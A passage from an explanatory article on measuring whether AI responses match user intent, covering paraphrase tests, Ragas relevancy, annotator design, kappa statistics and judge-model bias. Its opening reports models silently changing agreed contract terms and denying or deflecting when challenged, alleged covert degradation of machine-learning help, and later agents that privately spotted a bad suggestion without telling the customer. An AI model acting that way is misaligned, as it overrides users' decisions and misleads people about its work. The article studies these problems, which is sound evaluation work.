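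Changing negotiated payment terms from 30 days to 45 is different, because the parties have agreed on 30 and the user may not notice the new number before sending the contract. Even if 45 days would be fairer or more sensible, the model should not make the change silently. It could have kept the 30 days and suggested 45 in a sentence below the draft, so that the user could decide.

An evaluator who repeats the test should record whether a competent professional would have made each change and whether the response disclosed it. A single override rate does not distinguish a standard legal caveat from a rewritten deal.

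#### What a model's confession is worth

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, over four turns. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgment. In 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

The admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything, and models do often agree with a user who accuses them. A simple control would be to make the same accusation about 65 responses that followed the request exactly. If the model confesses to many of those too, the 75.4% means very little.

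Breunig was writing about a wave of complaints in November 2026 that Claude was secretly sabotaging people's work, especially in machine learning. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that Anthropic blamed excessive caution. A spokesperson said the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, although it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training.

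Users had some reason to be suspicious. According to Breunig, Anthropic had earlier planned safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at some machine-learning work without users' knowledge, but dropped the plan after criticism. Marking units would not detect such a limit, because a deliberately weakened answer may contain no unrequested sentences.

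## Testing understanding by rephrasing the question

Marking a response unit by unit takes a careful reader and a request record for every prompt. Two easier methods need no reference answer, and software can do most of the work. The first is to reword the request and check whether the response stays the same. The second is to infer from the response which question it seems to answer.

### Same purpose, different words

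Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test whether a model understands what users want. By their definition, it does if it gives the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every phrasing of a request, and different responses when the purpose changes. For example, it should respond the same way to a traveller who asks for the quickest route to Terminal B and one who asks about shortcuts to Terminal B, but differently to one who asks how crowded Terminal B is. The second condition is needed because a model that gave the same reply to every request would meet the first.

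To measure this, an evaluator sends each prompt many times and gives every response a number. The variance of those numbers (their average squared distance from the mean) then splits into three shares:

- Intent sensitivity is the share that comes from differences between purposes.
- Articulation sensitivity is the share that comes from differences between phrasings of the same purpose.
- Model uncertainty is the rest, which comes from differences between responses to the identical prompt.

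If *v* is the number, *I* the intent and *p* the prompt, the shares are

intent sensitivity = Var(E[*v* | *I*]) ÷ Var(*v*)

articulation sensitivity = E[Var(E[*v* | *p*] | *I*)] ÷ Var(*v*)

model uncertainty = E[Var(*v* | *p*)] ÷ Var(*v*)

where E is an average and Var a variance. They always add up to 1.

Suppose some tenants want to delay a rent increase and others want the landlord to explain it. A reader scores each email from 0 to 1 for how clearly it asks for a delay.

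| Purpose | Phrasing | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | "Ask her to delay it until June" | 0.9 |
| Delay | "See if she'd hold off until June" | 0.7 |
| Explanation | "Ask her why the rent is going up" | 0.2 |
| Explanation | "Get her to explain the increase" | 0.2 |

Suppose also that the variance among responses to any one prompt is 0.02. The calculation goes like this:

- The two purposes average 0.8 and 0.2. Each is 0.3 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between purposes is 0.3² = 0.09.
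- The two delay phrasings are each 0.1 from their average, which gives a variance of 0.01. The explanation phrasings don't differ, so theirs is 0. The average is 0.005.
- The variance within prompts is 0.02.

The total is 0.115, so intent sensitivity is 78%, articulation sensitivity 4% and model uncertainty 17% (rounding accounts for the missing 1%). Most of the variation comes from what the tenants want, which is a good result.

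Kunievsky and Evans also combine the shares into an index. They first divide intent sensitivity by the sum of intent and articulation sensitivity, which gives 95% here. The index is the harmonic mean of that ratio and intent sensitivity, or 0.86. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model can't get a high index by ignoring both phrasing and purpose.

### Making paraphrases by translation

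The test needs many phrasings with exactly the same meaning, which are hard even for people to write. Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 translate each English question into one language, then into another, and then back into English. They drew the two languages at random from a list of 11, always including Chinese, Japanese or Arabic because these differ so much from English. GPT-4.1 then rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning or the speaker's perspective. The researchers kept the 10 paraphrases that differed most from each other out of 500 per question.

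Translation can change the meaning. "Until June" might come back as "by June". *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes build up as models translate a text repeatedly, and that longer chains and extra languages usually make this worse. Restrictive prompts and less random output reduced these changes. Kunievsky and Evans used no more than two intermediate languages in their chains and told the translator not to add or remove anything.

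Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the original intent and the other judged that 91% did, but they rarely agreed on which ones had failed. Of the 25 paraphrases that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only three. Choosing the 10 most different paraphrases may also favour those whose meaning has shifted.

Kunievsky and Evans argue that such shifts are unlikely to explain the differences between models, since every model received the same prompts. But the shifts may not affect every model equally. If a paraphrase changes the meaning slightly, a model that responds to small differences in meaning will change its answer, which raises its articulation sensitivity, while a model that barely reacts to the prompt will not. An evaluator with only a few requests to test should have people approve each paraphrase against the request record.

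### What the test found in five models

The experiment used estimation questions from five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. GPT-4.1 wrote 24 questions for each domain, leaving a blank for the part that changes the intent. One question asks how many days a food lasts in a typical American grocery store, and 12 foods, including milk, eggs and lettuce, fill the blank. Each model answered every combination of question, filling and paraphrase about 25 times, producing nearly 1.8 million responses in all. Another model extracted the number from each response.

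The five models were LLaMA 3B, 8B and 70B from Meta and Gemma 12B and 27B from Google, where the number gives the parameters in billions. Changes in intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smaller LLaMA models and about 50% for the other three models. Gemma 12B did nearly as well as LLaMA 70B with about a sixth as many parameters. LLaMA 70B had the highest intent sensitivity in health and transportation, and Gemma 27B had the highest in the other three domains.

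The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. In an extreme case, Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Its answers clustered around 40 hours for some phrasings and between 60 and 80 for others, and were often above 100 for still others. Phrasing accounted for 69% of the variance on that question and intent for 16%.

The small models seem steadier only because their answers hardly varied with the question. When LLaMA 3B estimated the number of bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, it gave much the same spread of answers for mornings, evenings and weekends. Model uncertainty was 93%.

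These percentages are better for comparing models than for measuring how much a model understands. Some fillings have nearly the same correct answer. For example, one question asks how many calories an adult burns in an hour of various activities, and a model that understood it perfectly should give similar numbers for reading and typing. The percentages also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it reduced model uncertainty, especially in the small models, so an evaluator should use the same temperature throughout. The paper also reports an average articulation sensitivity of about 16% in one robustness check and 27% in another, although both include a standard Gaussian analysis.

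The questions are also much easier to interpret than many real requests. A model only has to read one word to notice that the intent has changed from milk to eggs. Nothing in the experiment resembles the cupcake question, where the user's goal differs from what the words literally ask. The models tested are no longer close to the leading ones, and none of them is a reasoning model.

Cutting the responses per prompt from 25 to five left the average shares almost unchanged, so the method can be reused with fairly little computation. When the responses are categories such as "approve" and "reject", Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. They tried this on loan decisions and found that LLaMA 70B responded strongly to the applicant's finances, but that some phrasings of the bank's instructions also shifted its decisions. For free text such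 as the landlord email, someone has to choose what to score, and a person or judge model has to score it.

### Consistently wrong

A model that misreads every phrasing in the same way does well on this test. Suppose a model swaps the two groups of tenants, so that those who want a delay get emails asking for an explanation, and vice versa. The mean scores become 0.2 and 0.2 for the first purpose and 0.9 and 0.7 for the second. The shares are still 78%, 4% and 17%, even though every tenant gets the wrong email.

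Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to measure consistency separately from correctness. They give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. If it gives the same outdated answer to every phrasing of a question about 2023, it may well have understood the question. That's fair when the model lacks the facts, but a consistent misreading can produce the same pattern, and the shares can't distinguish the two.

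An evaluator can also score each response as correct or incorrect and split the variance of those scores to see whether errors depend on the question's purpose or its phrasing. But this requires a standard of correctness, which the method otherwise doesn't need, and it can't explain the errors of a model that is always wrong, because the scores don't vary.

The definition of intent causes another problem. Kunievsky and Evans treat two prompts as having the same intent if they call for the same distribution of outputs. In their example, one prompt asks whether a fair coin will land heads (1) or tails (0), and the other asks whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive (1) or negative (0). Both call for 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so they share an intent by this definition, but most people would say they are different questions. The experiment mostly avoids the problem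 because the researchers fixed the intents in advance by filling in the blanks.

The three shares also capture less than the definition requires, because they compare only the average response to each phrasing. Suppose one phrasing always produces emails that score 0.5, while another produces emails that score 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The averages match, so articulation sensitivity is zero, even though a tenant would notice the difference.

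### Working backwards from the answer

A simpler method needs only one response. If the response addresses the question, a reader who sees only the response should be able to guess the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to a language model.

Ragas has a language model read the answer and write several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction. The score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the original:

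answer relevancy = (1/*n*) × Σ sim(*q*, *qᵢ*)

Here *q* is the original question, *qᵢ* is one of the *n* generated questions, and *n* is 3 by default. In an example from the Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy*, the question is "When was the first super bowl?" and an answer with the date, January 15, 1967, scores 0.917. A wrong date should score about the same, because it would lead to the same generated questions. Like intent match, this measure is designed not to depend on whether the answer is true.

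The documentation also shows how the method should catch an omission. If a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location, the generated questions will all be about location. They will be less similar to the original question, so the score will fall.

#### Agreement with human ratings

Es and colleagues tested the measure on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one, and people chose the more relevant of the two. Ragas's results matched their choices 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10. Random choices would match about half the time. Es and colleagues attributed the disagreements to subtle differences between the answers, which means the measure often misses subtle omissions.

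Later tests are less encouraging. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Ragas for the programming language R and compared its scores with two annotators' ratings of 90 answers. After the researchers converted the scores to the annotators' three-point scale, they matched the ratings exactly for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the source document. But the annotators rated nearly every answer fully relevant. Giving every answer that rating would have matched them more often than Ragas did on all three documents, with 100% agreement on two and at least 91% on the third. On the third document, the only one where the annotators marked any answers down, Ragas gave lower scores to different answers (weighted kappa of −0.066).

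The scores are also hard to interpret. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, found that the average score for answers based on the right passage ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 with the same language model, depending on the embedding model. A cutoff such as "above 0.8 is relevant" therefore only makes sense if the embedding model stays the same. With one embedding model, answers based on the right passage averaged 0.78 and those based on the wrong passage averaged 0.74. This small gap isn't necessarily a fault, because an answer based on the wrong passage can address the question and still be false.

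Anyone who checks such a score against human ratings should include at least two systems. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) compared measures from Ragas and three other libraries with human ratings of one system's answers to 96 questions. Brabant points out that a measure could correlate with those ratings just by detecting which questions are easy, without using the answers. Such a measure would give every system the same score. Comparing different systems' answers to the same question removes this problem.

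#### Answers that repeat the question

The easiest way for an answer to let a reader guess the question is to repeat it. A language model given the answer "The first Super Bowl was held on the day of the first Super Bowl" would probably generate the question "When was the first Super Bowl?" That is almost identical to the original question, so this useless answer could score higher than one that gives the date.

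Some versions have a partial safeguard. The one in ragR gives zero to noncommittal answers such as "I don't know", which may also catch some empty repetition. But it also penalises honest reports that the documents don't contain the answer. *SCORE* (2026) instead masks specialist terms that appear in both the question and the answer, so that shared vocabulary counts for less. That should help with technical questions, but an answer can also repeat the question in ordinary words, which aren't masked.

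In the landlord example, a good email doesn't mention the 120-word limit or the instruction to keep quiet about moving out, so the generated questions won't mention them either. An email that reveals the possible move could even score higher, because the generated questions would then mention moving out, as the original request does. Embeddings are also often poor at separating sentences that differ only in a date or a "not", so "until July" may score nearly as well as "until June".

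The generated questions are more useful than the score because they give a rough guess at the request the model seems to have answered. Without them, an evaluator has to infer that request from the response. If a generated question is "How can I ask my landlord to cancel a rent increase?", an evaluator can compare it with the request record and see that the model misread "delay".

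## Organising human annotators independently of the model under test

Paraphrase tests and reconstructed questions can flag a suspicious response, but a person usually has to decide whether it did what the user asked. That person's marks should depend only on the request and the response. In practice, they also depend on how confident the response sounds and on what the annotator read before it. This procedure keeps out most of those influences:

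1. One group writes the request record before anyone sees a response.
2. A different group scores the responses against the record.
3. The evaluator removes the models' names and gives each annotator the responses in a different random order.
4. The evaluator also removes the model's reasoning and, where possible, its own restatement of the request.
5. Annotators score intent match first. Other people check the facts, or the same people do so later.
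6. Two annotators score each response without consulting each other. A third person settles their disagreements, and the evaluator keeps all the marks.

### Separate writers and scorers

People who write a request record know what they meant by it and may read that meaning into a response. Suppose the response is an email asking the landlord to "hold off for three months". The writer of the record knows that three months from March is June, and may pass the email without noticing that it never names the month. A scorer who has only the record will either fail the email or ask whether the phrase counts. The writer should answer such questions in writing, for all the scorers at once.

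*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, separated task writing from grading. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, and OpenAI recruited additional experts to grade the results for 220 of the tasks. The graders compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional, and explained their choices in writing.

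### Hiding which model wrote the response

Annotators can recognise a model by its style even when its name has been removed. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work. An evaluator who also leaves them in can ask annotators, after scoring, to guess which model wrote each response. If the guesses are no better than chance, style probably didn't reveal much.

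Shuffling matters because annotators compare each response with the ones before it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a model's outputs. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. If every annotator saw the responses in the same order, the desire to be consistent would affect the grades of the same responses each time.

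Length is harder to hide from annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators gave longer responses higher overall ratings, up to the point where the responses became repetitive. This may not be pure bias, since the extra length may sometimes have been useful. But a user who asked for a short email doesn't want a long one. Asking annotators a separate yes-or-no question about each constraint leaves less room for a general preference for long text to affect their ratings.

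### Confident wording and the model's own account

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing the annotators these instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a sample themselves for comparison. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

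| Tone | Misstated the request: crowdworkers | Misstated the request: researchers | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, although the researchers found the most there. A response "misstated the request" if it misrepresented or changed information the user had supplied, which is close to misreading the request. Anyone evaluating intent match therefore has to account for tone, even if someone else is checking the facts.

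The researchers acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased, and their percentages come from only about 60 responses per tone, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the crowdworkers' share fell as the tone became more confident while the researchers' share rose, which is hard to explain by strictness alone.

A response's tone had no significant effect on whether crowdworkers noticed irrelevant content or broken formatting rules. They can probably answer a question like "Is the email under 120 words?" reliably, but "Does the email keep to the facts the user gave?" needs a more careful annotator, with the user's message open beside the response.

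A model's restatement of the request can have a similar effect to a confident tone. Suppose a response begins "Here's a polite email asking your landlord to delay the increase until June", but the email gives no date. An annotator who has just read "June" may not notice that the date is missing. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from two studies that didn't test restatements. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels tended to adopt them, and Hosking and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on convincing but wrong explanations.

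Some restatements help the user and should count toward the score. For example, "I've assumed that the higher rent starts on March 1" lets the user correct a wrong assumption. The annotator can mark the email alone first, then see the whole response and mark the notes around the email.

Annotators should not see the model's private reasoning at any stage, because the user usually doesn't see it. In XYEval, some agents identified a suggestion as bad in their reasoning but never told the customer. An annotator who read that reasoning might give them credit for recognising the problem.

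### Scoring intent match apart from truth

People find it hard to judge one quality of a text without being influenced by the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues gave annotators some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The annotators rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt.

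The annotators had instructions to judge each kind of error separately, with the example of a response that is correct but irrelevant. Such instructions are evidently not enough to keep the judgments separate.

This experiment shows that an irrelevant response looks less true. A false response probably also looks less relevant, though the experiment doesn't show this. Scoring intent match before checking the facts prevents this second effect, except when a falsehood is obvious, because annotators don't yet know which claims are wrong. Giving the fact-checking to other people is better, because then neither score can affect the other.

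Overall ratings need their own annotators too. In the same study, people who had just checked a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't seen the list. Hosking and colleagues therefore barred participants from doing more than one type of task. Refusals lowered overall ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much less effect.

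OpenAI was already collecting separate marks for following instructions and for making things up in 2022, for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings. Labelers rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction, whether it satisfied the constraints in the request and whether it contained invented information. The job-loss email would pass on the instruction and constraint questions and fail on the one about invention. But the same labeler gave all the marks for a response, so one mark could still influence another through a halo effect.

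Many benchmarks could use this approach. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 61.2% set out to measure something with several components. It recommends measuring each component separately.

### When annotators change their minds about the criteria

The main objection to writing the criteria first is that people don't fully know their criteria until they have seen some responses. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. In their study, nine practitioners checked a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

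Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, both wanted to require only that most be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The Nike case reveals a gap in the criterion that someone could have filled in advance, whereas changing "every" to "most" lowers the standard to suit the model. Both could happen with the landlord email. If an annotator finds that some models offer two drafts, and the record doesn't say whether the 120-word limit applies to each draft or to both together, the evaluator should decide. But if the annotator finds that most drafts have about 125 words and starts to treat "under 120" as "roughly 120", the evaluator should refuse the change, because the user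 asked for fewer than 120.

A pilot set is the best way to find gaps in the criteria. The annotators mark a small set of responses that won't count towards the results, preferably from several models, and write down every case the criteria don't settle. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples first, which seems a sensible minimum. The evaluator then revises the criteria, freezes them and has the annotators rescore the pilot set from the beginning. If they still disagree about the same cases, the revision didn't work.

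People can interpret the same frozen wording differently. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model shouldn't extract "#Nike" at all, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The frozen criteria should therefore include a few marked examples, especially borderline ones.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that evaluation criteria ever settle completely, since their participants kept adapting the criteria to the outputs. They compare this to courts refining the law as new cases arrive. A new model may well fail in a way that no pilot response did. If it does, the evaluator has to revise the criteria and rescore every model.

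Their finding applies less strongly to a request someone else wrote. The nine practitioners were deciding what they themselves wanted from the model, so they were entitled to change their minds. An annotator scoring the landlord email isn't entitled to change what the tenant wanted.

It's also unclear how much of the drift is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed the drift, and found that people who had seen the outputs tended to add criteria about formatting and readability. The paper raises the question of whether they had refined their standards or were just reacting to those particular outputs. If the user didn't ask for a certain format, a criterion about format belongs in a separate style score.

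### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators each decide whether 200 responses did what the user asked.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 150 | 15 |
| Annotator A: no | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

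Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The calculation goes like this:

- Each annotator says yes to 165 responses (82.5%) and no to 35 (17.5%).
- By chance, both would say yes 0.825² = 68.1% of the time and no 0.175² = 3.1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 71.1%.
- Kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.48.

The annotators therefore achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

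Kappa can be surprisingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. Saparina and Lapata report a kappa of about 0.30 for their passage questions, although all three annotators agreed on 81% of the pairs, so any two annotators agreed about 87% of the time. But 90% of the judgments were positive, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, which leaves little room to do better. They also report a value of 0.84 for Gwet's AC1, a statistic that such lopsided data affects much less.

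For the 200 responses above, AC1 is 0.79. Brennan and Prediger's version of kappa, which assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%, is 0.70. An evaluator could truthfully report 0.48, 0.70 or 0.79 for the same marks. It's best to publish the four counts in the table so readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

When one annotator passes a response, the other also passes it 91% of the time (150 of 165), but when one fails a response, the other also fails it only 57% of the time (20 of 35). The low kappa reflects a real problem here, because the evaluator mainly wants to find the failures.

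Careful experts often do no better. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently classify 46 of their papers, and the average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.52. Agreement between GDPval's graders averaged 70.8%, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. Each grader gives a score of 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores.

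Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa because their scores are ordered, but weighted versions of kappa can handle ordered scores. Kappa's correction for chance agreement would have helped interpret their finding that graders agreed more about weaker models. They attribute this to weaker models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. That may be true, but GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so two graders who picked winners at random with those odds would agree about 78% of the time.

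### When the request causes the disagreement

Low agreement can come from careless annotators or from ambiguous requests, so the evaluator can start by checking where the 30 disagreements fall. If most of them involve one annotator who passes nearly everything, that annotator may not be reading closely. The evaluator can test this with responses to the wrong prompt, like those Hosking and colleagues used. If 20 of the 30 come from four requests, those requests probably have more than one fair reading.

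HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, provides evidence on how often each explanation applies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the test contains 5,000 realistic scenarios that doctors helped write and about 48,000 criteria. It scores instruction following separately from accuracy and completeness. A judge model does the routine scoring, but doctors also marked some responses, and their marks can be compared.

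*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why the doctors disagreed. The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variance, so replacing the strictest and most lenient doctors would change little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Medical uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't settle the right answer, made no difference.

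That supports fixing unclear requests before blaming the annotators, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing together explained only about 3% of the variance. About 82% was specific to individual cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the text predicted much of it. An evaluator who clarifies every request should still expect plenty of disagreement, and can't reliably choose in advance which responses need a second annotator.

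When a request is ambiguous, the evaluator should ask the user what they meant if possible, since annotators may agree on the wrong reading. If the user can't be reached, annotators can note which reading each response addresses. If the readings require incompatible responses, the evaluator should report those requests separately, because pushing annotators to agree would raise kappa without making the request any clearer.

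#### What the third person does

The third annotator should see the record and the response, but not the earlier marks. Mixing in some responses on which the first two agreed also helps. Otherwise the third annotator knows that every case is difficult, and nobody catches errors that the first two both made.

Such shared errors can be common. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts independently review each programming problem. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. The rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model struggled with, but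 the flawed problems they found (about 82) already make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Checking only the failures, as this audit did, tends to raise a model's score because it can correct only responses wrongly marked as failures. An evaluator should also recheck some passes.

The original marks are worth keeping after the third person has decided. In the example with 200 responses, the pass rate could be from 75% to 90%, depending on how the third person settles the 30 disagreements. A reader who sees only the final figure, say 82%, might conclude that a rival model with 85% is clearly better.

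Disagreement between annotators can itself be informative. Suppose an email to a landlord includes the sentence "I'm still working out my plans for the summer". One annotator sees a hint that the tenant might move out, and the other doesn't. However a third person settles the disagreement, the split suggests that some landlords would read it as a hint, so the user would be better off without that sentence.

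HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor for doctors' own use of AI, settles disagreements earlier. According to Corti's *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, a page promoting the company's medical AI, three or more physicians write and adjudicate the criteria for each of the 525 tasks over three rounds. This should make the criteria clearer, but scores based on the final version don't show which criteria the physicians disagreed about. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored physicians who had unlimited time and access to the web. About a third of the examples come from doctors trying to make models fail, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use.

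### Why professionals rejected the models' work

Because GDPval's graders explained their choices, Patwardhan and colleagues could count the reasons. In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give a detailed breakdown as a percentage of all the samples graded. Here it is, with the subtypes added together:

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
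| Didn't follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Bad formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failures to follow instructions were three to seven times as common as factual errors and made up 55–71% of the failures with a listed reason, so a factuality test would have missed most of what these professionals complained about.

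About five in six instruction failures were omissions, such as a missing file or section, and the rest were files in the wrong format. The breakdown has no category for misreadings or unrequested additions, though graders may have mentioned them in comments that didn't fit any category. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the listed reasons cover only 14.8% of its samples, so most of its losses have no listed reason.

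A language model sorted the graders' comments into these categories, and the results may depend on how it did so. In the October 2025 version of the paper, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the revised figures, GPT-5 has more problems with instructions than with formatting, and Claude has the fewest. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by having the graders choose a category when they write their comments.

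The reasons also depend on who is grading. When other experts looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better than the human's in 23% of ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Most often, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model's work matched or beat the professionals' in about 74% of comparisons, up from 47.6% for the best model in the original paper. The poster says that instruction following is still the main cause of failure, but it illustrates this with the 2025 models, so it may not be true of the newest ones.

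GDPval's requests are clearer than many real ones. Professionals rated 89% of them as well specified and about 8% as underspecified. GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their original length on average, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Grading of this quality took more than an hour per comparison on average, and each model needed 1,980 comparisons. Short responses take far less time to check. If an email takes two minutes, two people can each mark the same 200 landlord emails in less than 14 hours of combined work.

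## Using a judge model and correcting for its errors

Having two people mark 10,000 landlord emails would take nearly 700 hours combined, so most evaluators use a judge model for a job of that size. A judge model gets some responses wrong, and marking more responses doesn't help if its mistakes are mostly in one direction. But an evaluator can measure how often the judge is wrong on a smaller set that people have also marked, and adjust the score accordingly.

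### What to show the judge

The judge needs the user's message, the response, and one requirement from the request record. For the June constraint, a prompt might say:

> Below are a user's request, one requirement from it and a response. Quote the part of the response that is relevant to the requirement, or write "nothing". Then answer yes or no: does the response meet the requirement? Don't consider whether its claims are true or whether it is well written.
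>
> Requirement: the email asks for the delay to last until June. "A few months" or a different month does not meet it.

The judge's prompt should leave out the name of the model that wrote the response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a response as the judge's own work, or as another model's, biases the verdict.

Asking about one requirement at a time takes six calls per landlord email instead of one, but it makes the judge much more accurate. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 both ways. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was 82% with one criterion per call and 70% with the whole checklist at once. In both cases it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, which added about seven points. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which such explanations added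 little once the criteria were clear, so explanations may help mainly when criteria are vague.

Catching additions such as the invented job loss requires another set of calls, in which the judge checks whether the record supports each sentence of the email.

One judge prompt in GTAlign, a method for training assistants, shows how to use a request record. For writing tasks, Zhu and colleagues give the judge the user's intent and explain that the assistant never saw it. The judge can then compare the response with what the user wanted, while giving credit for a clarifying question if the request left that unclear. For example, if the record says that the tenant starts a new job in June but the tenant didn't tell the model, the judge shouldn't fail the email for leaving the job out.

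The rest of that prompt is less useful to copy because it uses a single score from 0 to 4 for both whether the response addresses the intent and whether it resembles an ideal answer in structure, tone or content. A good email could lose points for differing from the ideal one.

### How a judge loses its independence

A judge can be too close to the model under test in several ways:

- It is the same model or a close relative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was both a judge and a contestant in ComplexIF.
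- It wrote the request record or the labels, as a Claude model did for XYBench. Any misreading in the record then carries over into the verdicts.
- It helped train the model under test, by writing training examples or scoring practice responses.
- It misreads the request in the same way, even though the two models are unrelated. Only five of 53 models consistently chose driving in the car wash test, so a judge picked at random might well have marked "walk" as correct.

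A record written by people is the best protection against the judge misreading a question the same way the model did, because the judge no longer has to work out for itself that the car must be at the car wash.

GTAlign has several of these problems at once. The model under test was a small Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model from the same family. Qwen3-32B also wrote the responses in the small model's training examples and scored its responses during further training. Some of the measured improvement may therefore show only that the small model learned to write responses that Qwen3-32B scores highly. Zhu and colleagues also ran a user study in which satisfaction rose by 11.3%, which is better evidence that the responses improved.

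*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model derived from the judge or that the judge was derived from, or from another model in the judge's family. This bias was harder to detect than others. An evaluator can avoid a judge with the same name as the model under test, but may be unable to find out which models' text that model was trained on.

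### How much judges favour themselves

A strong model may prefer its own responses because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for ignoring this, since a model that always outperforms a much weaker one should always prefer its own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

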